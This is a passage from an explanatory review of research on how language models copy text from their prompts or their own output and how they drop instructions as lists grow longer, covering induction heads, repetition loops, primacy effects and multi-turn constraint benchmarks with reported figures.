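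The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is stronger for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models built only from attention layers, switching off induction heads greatly reduced this ability, which the researchers call strong, causal evidence. For large models, they rely mainly on the correlational evidence that induction heads appear at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. The researchers identify induction heads in models of every size by how they promote copying on repeated random tokens, so the heads clearly do promote copying, but this does not show how much of a large model's copying they account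 for.

Later experiments add causal evidence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on natural text and varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated word pair. Induction heads became stronger as that share rose, and none formed at the lowest setting, 30%. Repetition in the training text therefore affects whether the copying mechanism develops.

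Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, studied 100 texts in which a trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, had begun to repeat itself. They switched off attention heads at the point where the repetition started. Switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour sharply reduced the repetition. However, switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off more induction heads brought some of it back. Induction heads evidently contribute to repetition in this model, but other heads do too.

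Switching off induction heads is also a poor remedy. With the same 3% removed, the model's accuracy at recognising a pattern from ten examples fell by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Doan and colleagues had more success with "repetition neurons", individual units that become more active when the model repeats itself. Switching off 250 of these in the middle layers reduced repetition and did little damage to pattern recognition. An earlier study, *Repetition Neurons* (2024), found that these neurons share some layers with induction heads in Gemma-2B but that the two match poorly by layer in Pythia and LLaMA, which is another reason not to attribute all repetition to induction heads.

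### How repetition becomes a loop

GPT-2 often repeated the same text again and again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how this repetition builds up in a model with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, repeated each sentence 100 times in the model's context, and recorded the probability of every token in each repetition. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

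One earlier occurrence of a sentence made over 90% of the tokens more probable, even when the "sentence" was a string of random words. The probability then rose with nearly every further repetition until it reached a ceiling, and it rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Because the researchers changed only the number of copies in the context, this shows that repetition causes further repetition in the model they tested. They interpret this as the model having learned copying as an easy shortcut.

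Models seem to learn to copy from the ordinary repetition of words and phrases in their training text, and they then copy far more than a person would. Immediate repetition of a whole sentence made up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia data on which Xu and colleagues trained their model, so loops do not simply imitate the training text.

Greedy decoding makes loops worse in two ways. It produces high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves fastest, and it always continues the loop once the repeated token has become the most probable one. Suppose each token of a ten-token sentence has a 0.6 probability of being repeated. Greedy decoding will repeat the sentence every time, while sampling from the full distribution will repeat it exactly about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But if earlier repetitions have raised each probability to 0.99, sampling will also repeat the sentence about 90% of the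 time, so sampling helps most before a loop is established. Measured differences are smaller than this example might suggest. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), GPT-2's repetition score on one dataset was 0.36 with greedy decoding and 0.19 with nucleus sampling, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores were 0.26 and 0.19.

Loops that look identical can also start differently. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and found that 82% led to repetition under greedy decoding. They then put each repeated sequence twice in a new prompt, which made the model produce the same loop by copying. In these copied loops, the probability of the repeated tokens started low and rose quickly. In the natural loops, it was high from the start, and many heads each contributed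 a little. Two heads were active in both kinds of loop, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only after the text had repeated twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts a natural loop and that the repeated text then triggers copying. Their analysis measures what each head contributes without switching any off, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the work on Llama.

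### An irrelevant function in front of the task

These studies mostly concern models that repeat their own output. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested copying from the prompt. They used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code, and CodeGen, a similar model from Salesforce. For each of 164 programming problems, the model received the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and had to write the rest.

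Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated function before each problem. The function consisted of the first line and description of another, randomly chosen problem, followed by one line of code that did not solve that other problem, such as code that prints "Hello world!". They then checked whether the model's program worked and whether it contained that line of code word for word. The table gives the results for Codex with greedy decoding.

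| Inserted line | Working programs, without the function | Working programs, with it | Outputs containing the line, without the function | Outputs containing the line, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplemented` | 32.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 91.7% |
| `pass` | 32.9% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 92.7% |
| `assert False` | 32.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| `return False` | 32.9% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 65.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 32.9% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 62.2% |

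On average, Codex generated the line in 81% of cases with the irrelevant function and 4.5% without it. For CodeGen, the averages were 70.7% and 0%. Codex sometimes wrote `return False` even when the function's first line specified a different return type.

The problems were the same in both conditions, so inserting the unrelated function clearly caused the copying. Jones and Steinhardt looked only at outputs, so their experiment does not identify the mechanism. Still, the layout suits an induction head very well. The description in the inserted function ends with three quotation marks, followed by the useless line. The real description ends with the same three marks, and the model has to generate what comes next. The inserted function also resembles a worked example, and a model that is good at continuing patterns might reasonably treat it as one.

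In a further test, the inserted function was close to the right answer. It had the same first line as the real problem, followed by lines from a correct solution and then a loop that only printed the inputs. When the prompt contained at least one line of the solution, Codex reproduced the opening of that loop in 32% to 61% of its programs. Many of these programs did not copy the whole function, and in 3% to 11% of all outputs Codex worked the loop into a correct solution. GPT3-instruct similarly adapted a line of its instruction into a vague question about the missing shoes. Word-for-word checks would miss some of this partial copying.

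A short repeated phrase does not always have such an effect. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The model tended to favour the first document. If copying a phrase such as "is Agile" caused this preference, removing the phrase should have weakened it. Instead, the preference nearly doubled under neutral headings and did not detectably change under official-looking ones. The test covered only 13 word pairs and one model, but it is a reason not to assume that induction is the cause whenever a model favours something in its prompt.

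### What instruction tuning changes

Li and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning reduces repetition. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 had a rep-2 score of 47.8%. Tuning it on Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and responses, lowered the score to 15.1%, but tuning it instead on instructions that the researchers had built from Wikipedia text raised the score to 54.1%. The Alpaca data contained about half as much repetition as the Wikipedia data, and Li and colleagues conclude that low repetition in the tuning data may explain the improvement. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of task they contain, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition. It does show that the instruction format alone does not stop a model repeating itself.

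### Restating the question

Most recent work on prompt copying concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before they answer. These traces often begin by paraphrasing the question. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists "problem restatement" as a kind of reasoning step, with an example that begins "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out this question".

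Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, trained a detector for such restatements and found them in 71% to 86% of traces from three open reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of the models answered 63.8% of problems correctly when its trace began with a restatement and 57.2% when it did not. The model may restate easier problems more often, so this difference does not show that restating helps. Hao and colleagues therefore took traces that had led to wrong answers and inserted a restatement. Accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points for two reasoning models but did not change for a base model. The base model result counts against the idea that the gains came only from a second attempt.

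The reason restating might help is less certain. Hao and colleagues found that restating coincides with stronger attention to certain earlier parts of the text, and they think it refocuses the model on the problem. They also compared the average log-probability of each trace with and without its restatement. The difference was slightly larger for correct answers (2.52) than for wrong ones (2.44), but this gap is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A restatement also made both right and wrong reasoning after it more probable, with a slightly larger effect on wrong reasoning.

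*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that, when models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt in the input improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Most language models process text from left to right, so they read the early words of a prompt without information from the later ones. When the prompt is repeated, they can use the whole first copy while processing every word of the second. With reasoning switched on, the effect was neutral to slightly positive, perhaps because such models already repeat parts of the request themselves.

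### Copying from long prompts

Restating a short question costs little, but a model that copies from a long document can use up its whole output. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured this in seven reasoning models. Their test hides the facts needed for an arithmetic problem among thousands of tokens of irrelevant description. For a trace of m tokens, they count how many sequences of n consecutive tokens also occur in the prompt:

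overlap = matching sequences / (m − n + 1)

With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, overlap in three-token sequences ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose with prompt length in all seven models, reaching 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus at 64,000 tokens. Some of this rise could be accidental, since a longer prompt contains more three-token sequences to match. Ten-token sequences are much less likely to match by chance, yet those that matched the prompt made up 52.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's traces at the longest setting.

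Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. When less than 40% of the ten-token sequences in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces came from the prompt, the model was right 55% to 64% of the time. Above 40%, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern also held among problems with the same number of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But the copying may be a symptom of the failure, since a model that has lost track of a problem may copy because it is stuck.

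Fang and colleagues then changed the models' training reward, which was usually one point for a correct answer. They added a small bonus for overlap with the relevant parts of the prompt and a penalty for overlap with the rest. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average score on four other tests was 78.5 with the usual reward and 81.3 with both additions. Either addition alone lowered the score, to 72.0 with only the penalty and 73.4 with only the bonus. Copying therefore seems to help or harm depending on which text the model copies.

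One of their examples resembles GPT-2's old loops. An untreated Qwen model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of made-up words. It began to list and count them, copied thousands of words from the prompt, and reached its 16,384-token limit without answering. Unlike GPT-2's repetition of its instructions, this copying may have started as a sensible way to count.

Models can copy badly even when the task requires it. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce passages exactly. On contracts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 56.0% of cases and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano in 33.3%. Copying can also keep an answer accurate. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that responses that copied more from the supplied documents contained fewer unsupported claims, although this too is a correlation.

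### When a list replaces the report

The work on reasoning traces does not measure how often a recent model returns its instruction in place of the answer. One small clue comes from IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 required words. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt again whenever a model returned a list of constraints, which they defined as at least ten single words separated by commas. They also retried responses of fewer than 20 words, which they treated as refusals, and reports that a second model judged incoherent.

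A model that returns only a list of the required words is nearly copying the instruction, since it repeats words from the prompt without writing the report. Without the retry rule, such a list could have received a perfect score, because the benchmark only checks whether each word is present. The rule suggests that the researchers saw or expected this failure in 2025 models, but it does not show how often it happened. Because of the rule, IFScale's published accuracy covers only responses that passed these checks, so the benchmark can show which words a model left out of a report but not how often it failed to write one.

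## Are later instructions more likely to be ignored?

First-instruction bias means that a model ignores everything after the first sentence of an instruction. Most research since 2021 concerns two weaker claims. The first is primacy, in which a model satisfies earlier items in a list more often than later ones, though it may still satisfy most of the later ones. The second is an order effect, in which rearranging the same requirements makes the overall response better or worse.

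In the earlier ferry prompt, the required word comes before the word limit, so a model that favours earlier instructions would include "ferry" more often than it kept to the limit. But the limit may be harder to follow, so a fair test has to swap the two requirements or use requirements of similar difficulty. If the swap changed the total number of requirements the model met, that would be an order effect.

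Researchers usually call each checkable requirement a constraint. They report the per-constraint rate, which is the share of individual constraints a model satisfies, or the joint rate, which is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint.

### Up to 500 required words

IFScale, the business-report benchmark, has some of the longest instruction lists in this research. Every instruction has the same form, "Include the exact word" followed by a term, so Jaroslawicz and colleagues could lengthen the list without changing the kind of task. They took the terms from annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 500 that were hardest for a small model to generate. They tested lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10, with five random selections at each length. They ran 20 models from seven providers in 23 configurations, because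 three of the models ran at two reasoning settings. A program searched each generated report for the exact words.

Ten words caused little trouble, and every configuration included at least 92% of them. With 500 words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9%, which the paper's abstract gives as 68%. Between these extremes, Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline:

- **Threshold decline.** The model is almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then gets worse quickly. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3 included 97.8% of 250 words but 62.8% of 500.
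- **Linear decline.** Accuracy falls steadily. GPT-4.1 went from 95.4% at 100 words to 74.0% at 250 and 48.9% at 500.
- **Exponential decline.** Accuracy drops steeply at first and then levels off at around 7% to 15%. Llama 4 Scout included 54.4% of 50 words, 9.3% of 250 and 6.7% of 500.

Larger, newer and reasoning models generally did better, but Claude Opus 4 included only 44.6% of the 500 required words, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 52.7%.

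The program also sorted the errors into omissions, where the word leaves no trace in the report, and modifications, where a related form appears, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 500 words to include, omissions outnumbered modifications by at least four to one in every configuration, and by 35 to one for Llama 4 Scout. The missing words are like Hari, who was left out of the story about John, but the models did not drop everything after the first item.

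### How much worse late words fare

To measure primacy, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided each list into thirds and compared the error rates at its two ends:

primacy ratio = error rate in the last third / error rate in the first third

A ratio of 2 means the model missed late words twice as often as early ones. The table gives accuracy and primacy ratios for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, 100 words | Accuracy, 250 words | Accuracy, 500 words | Ratio, 100 words | Ratio, 250 words | Ratio, 500 words |
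|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| o3, high reasoning | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | 0.65 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 94.8% | 80.0% | 39.9% | 3.33 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0% | 44.5% | 27.2% | 3.37 | 2.89 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
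| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues report that bias is almost absent with very few instructions, peaks at around 150 to 200, and then falls towards a ratio of 1.0 to 1.5 for most models. The individual figures vary more than "universal", their term for the pattern, implies. With 100 words, seven of the 23 configurations had a ratio below 1, meaning that they missed early words more often. With 250 words, 21 of the 23 had a ratio above 1, and with 500 words all of them did, with ratios from 1.04 to 1.78.

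Some of the low ratios come from very few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about eight words in total across its five reports with 100 required words each, so one late miss and six early ones would produce its ratio of 0.17. With ten required words, many models made no errors, so their ratio is undefined. The evidence for primacy is much stronger with 250 or more required words, where most models missed many.

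The ratio falls for the longest lists partly because very high error rates limit how large it can be. Llama 4 Scout missed 93% of the 500 words, so its ratio could not have exceeded about 1.25 even if it had missed every word in the last two-thirds of the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret the convergence towards 1 as a shift from selective to uniform failure, but for the weakest models a ratio close to 1 was almost unavoidable.

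The ratio also doesn't show how many late words a model still includes. If the error rate in the middle third is halfway between those in the first and last thirds, GPT-4.1 mini, one of the most biased models, would have missed about 29% of the early words and 82% of the late ones in a list of 250. On the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed about 22% and 40% in a list of 500. It would still have included about 60% of the late words, so it was clearly not ignoring everything after the first instruction.

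### Models that favour the end of the list

Other models show the opposite tendency. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write a sentence containing between 3 and 20 given words. For each list length, they used 100 sets of words, shuffled the word order and ran the test 20 times. Shuffling matters because some words are much harder to include than others. In a separate test, GPT-4 included 92% of ordinary words but only 58% of compound words such as "jellyfish", and split the remaining compounds in two.

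GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13b included words from the start of the list more often. Li and colleagues report that LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b favoured words from the end. Their evidence on LLaMA3-8b is contradictory, since they also describe its chart as showing coverage that falls from the first word to the last. Even without that model, the two LLaMA2 models had opposite preferences despite belonging to the same family. Putting the most important requirement first could therefore help with one model and hurt with another. Some researchers, including a team at IBM, have found no position effect in their tests.

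A list of required words also has a weakness as a test. All the words have to fit into one coherent text, so a late word may be missing because the model can't find a natural place for it. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, avoided this by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless list of words to copy, with rules for replacing some of them with others. Each rule concerns one word and doesn't interfere with the rest, and a program can determine the right answer at every point. The rules came in random order. The experiment produced 642,430 replacements to check.

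Kutomanov's statistical model separates the effect of a rule's place in the list from the effects of the list's length, the text's length and the word's place in the answer. GPT-4o mini applied the first eight rules about equally well. It applied rules 65 to 128 less reliably than the first, by about 1.05 logits (units of log-odds), which would lower a 95% success rate to about 87%. It applied the last rules least reliably, although they were closest to the text. This is good evidence of primacy in GPT-4o mini, though the separation assumes that the effects of place and list length simply add up. The effect is also gradual, with no sharp drop after the first rule.

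### Putting the hard constraints first

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied a more varied mixture of constraints, such as a word limit, a ban on commas, a required keyword and a closing phrase. They gave each of 200 tasks ten combinations of seven constraints and put every combination in 12 orders, producing 24,000 prompts. They ranked the types of constraint by difficulty, counting those that models satisfied least often as the hardest.

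To describe an order, they compared it with the order that runs from hardest to easiest. Each pair of constraints is concordant if the harder one comes first and discordant if the easier one does. For n constraints:

order index = 2 × (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1))

The index is 1 when the constraints are ordered from hardest to easiest and −1 when they are ordered from easiest to hardest. For example, a word limit could be the hard constraint, a required word the medium one, and a postscript the easy one. These three constraints form three pairs and can be arranged in six orders.

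| Order | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, word, postscript | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit, postscript, word | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Word, limit, postscript | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Word, postscript, limit | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Postscript, limit, word | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Postscript, word, limit | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Zeng and colleagues tested the orders in two ways. In a single turn, the model received the task and all seven constraints together. Over several turns, a user gave the task and then added the constraints one by one, and the researchers scored only the final response.

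Zeng and colleagues found that models followed more constraints when the hardest came first, both in a single turn and over several turns. In a single turn, LLaMA3-8B followed 53.3% of constraints with the easiest first and 61.0% with the hardest first. Over several turns, the figures were 44.5% and 70.7%. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 5 points in a single turn from putting the hardest first, and LLaMA3-70B did clearly better with that order once there were nine constraints. Over several turns, all six models gained around 10 points or more.

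The table shows that different orders can share an index, so Zeng and colleagues checked whether such orders give similar results. LLaMA3-8B's rate stayed between 55.5% and 56.9% in three runs with different orders at an index of −0.05. The gap between the two extreme orders is several times larger than this 1.4-point range.

LLaMA3-8B almost never satisfied all seven constraints, even with the hardest first. The better order raised its joint rate only from 2.0% to 3.5% in a single turn and from 0.8% to 4.0% over several turns.

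### Why this is not simple primacy

Primacy alone does not make a model satisfy more constraints on average when the hard ones come first. Suppose the probability of satisfying constraint i in place k is aᵢ + bₖ, where aᵢ depends only on the constraint and bₖ gets smaller towards the end of the list. The expected number of satisfied constraints is then the sum of all the a's and b's, which is the same for every order. Rearranging the list changes which constraints the model tends to miss, but not the average number of misses.

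Reordering the constraints can change the total only if a good position helps some constraints more than others, or if the constraints affect each other. If an early position raised the success rate from 30% to 60% for a hard constraint but only from 90% to 95% for an easy one, putting the hard one first would raise the total. This explanation can be checked against LLaMA3-8B's success rates for each type of constraint. The table lists the types from hardest to easiest, according to Zeng and colleagues.

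| Type of constraint | One turn, easy first | One turn, hard first | Several turns, easy first | Several turns, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language of the response | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% | 57.8% | 85.1% |
| Capital or small letters | 49.6% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
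| Start or end of the response | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Content, such as a postscript | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |

The single-turn results partly fit the explanation. Language and punctuation constraints move towards the front of the list and improve a lot, while the two easiest types move towards the back and get somewhat worse. But keywords and letter case, which also rank in the easier half, improve by about 9 and 10 points.

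When the constraints are spread over several turns, the pattern nearly reverses. The hard-to-easy order moves the two easiest types of constraint to the final messages, where they improve by more than 60 points, and moves the length constraint to an early message, where it falls by 19. The model seems to favour recent constraints in this setting. The hard-to-easy order works best in both settings, but different constraints account for most of the gain in each.

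One possible reason is that some constraints affect the whole response and others only a small part of it. If a user asks for a postscript first and then for the response to be in another language, the model has to rewrite everything and may leave out the postscript. In the opposite order, it only has to add a line to text already in the right language. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why models did so badly on postscripts, titles and closing phrases when users asked for them early.

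### Requirements that accumulate in a conversation

Failing to follow early instructions later in a conversation is almost the opposite of first-instruction bias. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. The first message sets a task with one or more checkable instructions. The second and third messages each add another, such as writing everything in capital letters, and the earlier instructions still apply.

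All 14 models did worse with each turn. The average score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 in the first turn to 0.783 in the second and 0.707 in the third. Some of this decline would occur even without forgetting, because the score partly depends on how often a model follows all its instructions at once. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all three only 73% of the time. He and colleagues found more direct evidence of forgetting when they compared turns, as models increasingly broke instructions that they had followed earlier in the same conversation. Because the models had already followed these instructions, misunderstanding or inability can't explain the later failures.

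In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended such conversations to 50 turns. They collected constraints from real chats, such as avoiding the word "and" or answering entirely in Dutch, and combined them with simulated users who ask about their day. A turn succeeds only if the response satisfies every constraint in force. The table shows how the success rate changed from the first turn to the last.

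| How the constraints arrive | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | −26 points | −11 points |
| Three at the start | −38 points | −24 points |
| One at the start, replaced every ten turns | −23 points | −12 points |
| One at the start, another added every ten turns, up to three | −65 points | −40 points |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | −27 points | −9 points |

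The fall of 65 points is partly due to the scoring, because the conversation begins with one constraint and ends with three. A fairer comparison is with conversations that had three constraints from the start. After the third constraint arrived in turn 21, models did worse in the conversations that had added constraints gradually. Those constraints were on average more recent, so age alone can't explain the difference. Models may treat a new constraint as a replacement for the old one, even though the messages told them to keep following the earlier constraints.

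Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty retaining earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. They do not report which constraint the models broke, so *SEQUOR* is weaker evidence than *Multi-IF* that models lose the earlier requirements. *SEQUOR* does show that models can still follow a new instruction after a long conversation. When a user replaced the constraint, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then declined faster than it had at the start.

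Another language model judged the responses in *SEQUOR*, and in a separate check it wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that satisfied their constraint. Kutomanov points out that this error is about as large as the smallest decline the benchmark's summary reports for a single constraint. But a constant error would lower the scores in every turn without producing a decline. The judge saw only the response and the constraint, not the conversation, so there is no obvious reason for its error to grow with the number of turns.

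### Is attention the cause?

Jaroslawicz and colleagues attribute the peak in primacy to selective attention and suggest that it reflects a limitation in the models' architecture. However, they examined only the finished reports, so they could tell that late words go missing but not why. Architecture also doesn't easily explain why one of the two LLaMA2 models favoured early words and the other late ones, since both process the prompt from left to right through attention layers.

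Primacy could also arise while the model is writing. With 500 required words, o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. A model that works through the list in order and stops too soon will miss the late words, however well it attends to them. Similarly, when Li and colleagues asked for recipes with many ingredients, the models often opened with a sentence about the dish that named only a few of them, and then left out the rest. Kutomanov's replacement task removes much of this problem, since the rules don't compete for space in a report. GPT-4o mini still followed late rules less reliably, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

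Zeng and colleagues looked inside a model more directly. They estimated how much each word of the instruction influenced LLaMA3-8B's response, using 200 examples for each of three orders. In principle, the influence of an instruction token is the drop in a response token's probability when the instruction token is removed:

influence = p(response token | full text before it) − p(response token | same text without the instruction token)

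Repeating this for every pair of tokens would take too much computation, so they approximated it with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They then added up the influence of all the tokens in each constraint.

The constraints had the most total influence when they ran from hard to easy. The results for separate types also matched the model's accuracy. Most types had the most influence in the hard-to-easy order. The exceptions were content constraints and constraints on the start or end of the response, the same two types on which the model got worse in a single turn. When the constraints were in random order, the model gave similar weight to every position, which counts against a general preference for early constraints in this model.

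This match between influence and accuracy does not show that attention causes success, because greater influence could be a result of following the constraint. If a response ends with a required phrase, the words of that phrase will depend on the instruction that asked for it, whereas a response that omits the phrase has no such words. To find out whether attention is the cause, researchers would have to increase or reduce the model's attention to a constraint and see whether its accuracy changed. The match also does not explain the results over several turns, where constraints on content and on how a response starts or ends improved the most.

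In conversations, there is better evidence that models have trouble finding earlier instructions. *MMMT-IF* (2024) scatters requirements through a long conversation about images, so a model has to find them before it can follow them. Human raters followed 94% of the instructions on average. According to Kutomanov's summary, three models averaged 81% in the first turn and 64% in the twentieth, and repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the rate by 22.3 points. Since the repetition added no new requirements, much of the failure must have come from scattering them through the conversation. This does not identify a mechanism inside the model. Kutomanov suggests that earlier rules may interfere with later ones, but has not tested that idea.

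Position effects in some other tasks have become small in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from option A through D. When the models answered directly after five worked examples, the accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 points across positions, while that of GPT-5.2 varied by 2.2. Position barely affected models that reasoned at length before answering. But a model following a list of constraints must act on every item, not pick one as in a multiple-choice question. In IFScale, o3 also reasoned before it wrote. Given 250 words to include, it missed only 2.2% of them, but it missed late ones more than twice as often as early ones.

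## Is it the place or the number of instructions that makes a model drop some?

A model may drop the last of 100 instructions because it comes late in the list or because there are 99 others to follow. In a longer list, the last instruction comes later and there are more others to follow, so either could cause a failure. To separate the two effects, researchers can shuffle the instructions or compare the same position in lists of different lengths.

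A longer list can also make a model worse at following instructions in two ways. Each instruction may become harder to follow, which lowers the per-constraint rate. Each added instruction is another chance to fail, which lowers the joint rate even if the per-constraint rate stays the same.

### Up to twelve constraints in random order

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. A program drew the constraints from 36 types, rejected combinations that no text could satisfy, and shuffled the rest. An example prompt requires a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using only words of up to eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs also did all 369,753 scoring checks.

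Vasileva found hardly any difference in success between early and late places in the list when hard and easy types of constraint were shuffled. For lists of 2 to 12 constraints, the correlation between place and success had an average size of 0.029, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

The largest correlation between a constraint's position and whether it was followed was −0.073, for lists of five. If it describes single pass-or-fail checks, even this small correlation corresponds to a drop of about ten percentage points from the first constraint to the fifth. But later constraints did slightly better in lists of three and eleven and slightly worse in lists of five and ten, which doesn't look like a general preference for early instructions. The correlation pools all 15 models, so opposite preferences in different models could still have cancelled out.

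The result also doesn't contradict the finding by Zeng and colleagues that models do better when the hardest constraints come first. They compared whole orderings of the constraints, while random shuffling averages over all of those orderings.

The number of constraints clearly mattered. With k constraints in the prompt, the average model followed this curve closely:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

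Each added constraint reduced the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The constraints in the longer lists were no harder, judging by how often models satisfied each type on its own.

Some of this decline happened because models ran out of tokens. Most had 4,096 for their reasoning and answer together. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude 4.7 Opus to 16,384, the model rose from tenth place to second. With a different token limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 87.7% of its per-constraint rate with each added constraint, rather than 73.0%. The scoring program also misread some answers. In a sample of failures on one type of constraint, which asks for a ranked list, about 27% of the answers were in the right order.

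### Why the joint rate falls so fast

If failures are independent, the joint rate for k constraints is the per-constraint rate raised to the power k. The table applies this to the rates from Vasileva's formula. The last column gives Vasileva's fitted curve for the joint rates, e^(−0.376k) + 0.003.

| Constraints | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate if failures were independent | Fitted joint rate |
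|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| 6 | 48.0% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 0.08% | 5.2% |
| 12 | 29.5% | under 0.0001% | 1.4% |

With eight constraints, the observed joint rate was 5.7%, slightly above the fitted curve and more than 70 times the rate that independent failures would give. Yet Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent and the joint rate as approximately the product of the individual rates, so the 70-fold difference needs explaining.

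Part of the gap between 0.08% and 5.7% comes from averaging over models that differ widely. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. That is much more than 0.08%, but only about a quarter of 5.7%.

Differences in difficulty between constraints do not explain the gap. Suppose models always satisfy half of the constraint types and never satisfy the other half, so the average rate is 50%. A prompt with two randomly drawn constraints succeeds only if both are easy, which happens 25% of the time and equals 0.5². Mixing easy and hard constraints at random therefore doesn't raise the joint rate above the product of the average rates. Vasileva's program rejected impossible combinations, so the draws were not perfectly random, and this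 may have shifted the result somewhat.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from failures that occur together in the same response. The average correlation between the failures of two constraints was only 0.067, but if every pair in every language model had this correlation, a beta-binomial calculation for eight constraints would raise the expected joint rate from 1.5% to about 2.7%. The 0.067 figure also uses the median language model for each pair, so it gives little weight to models whose failures are strongly correlated.

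Vasileva's results suggest several reasons for the bunching:

- **Shared features.** A response with the wrong number of sentences also fails an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. The failures of these two constraints had a correlation of 0.501.
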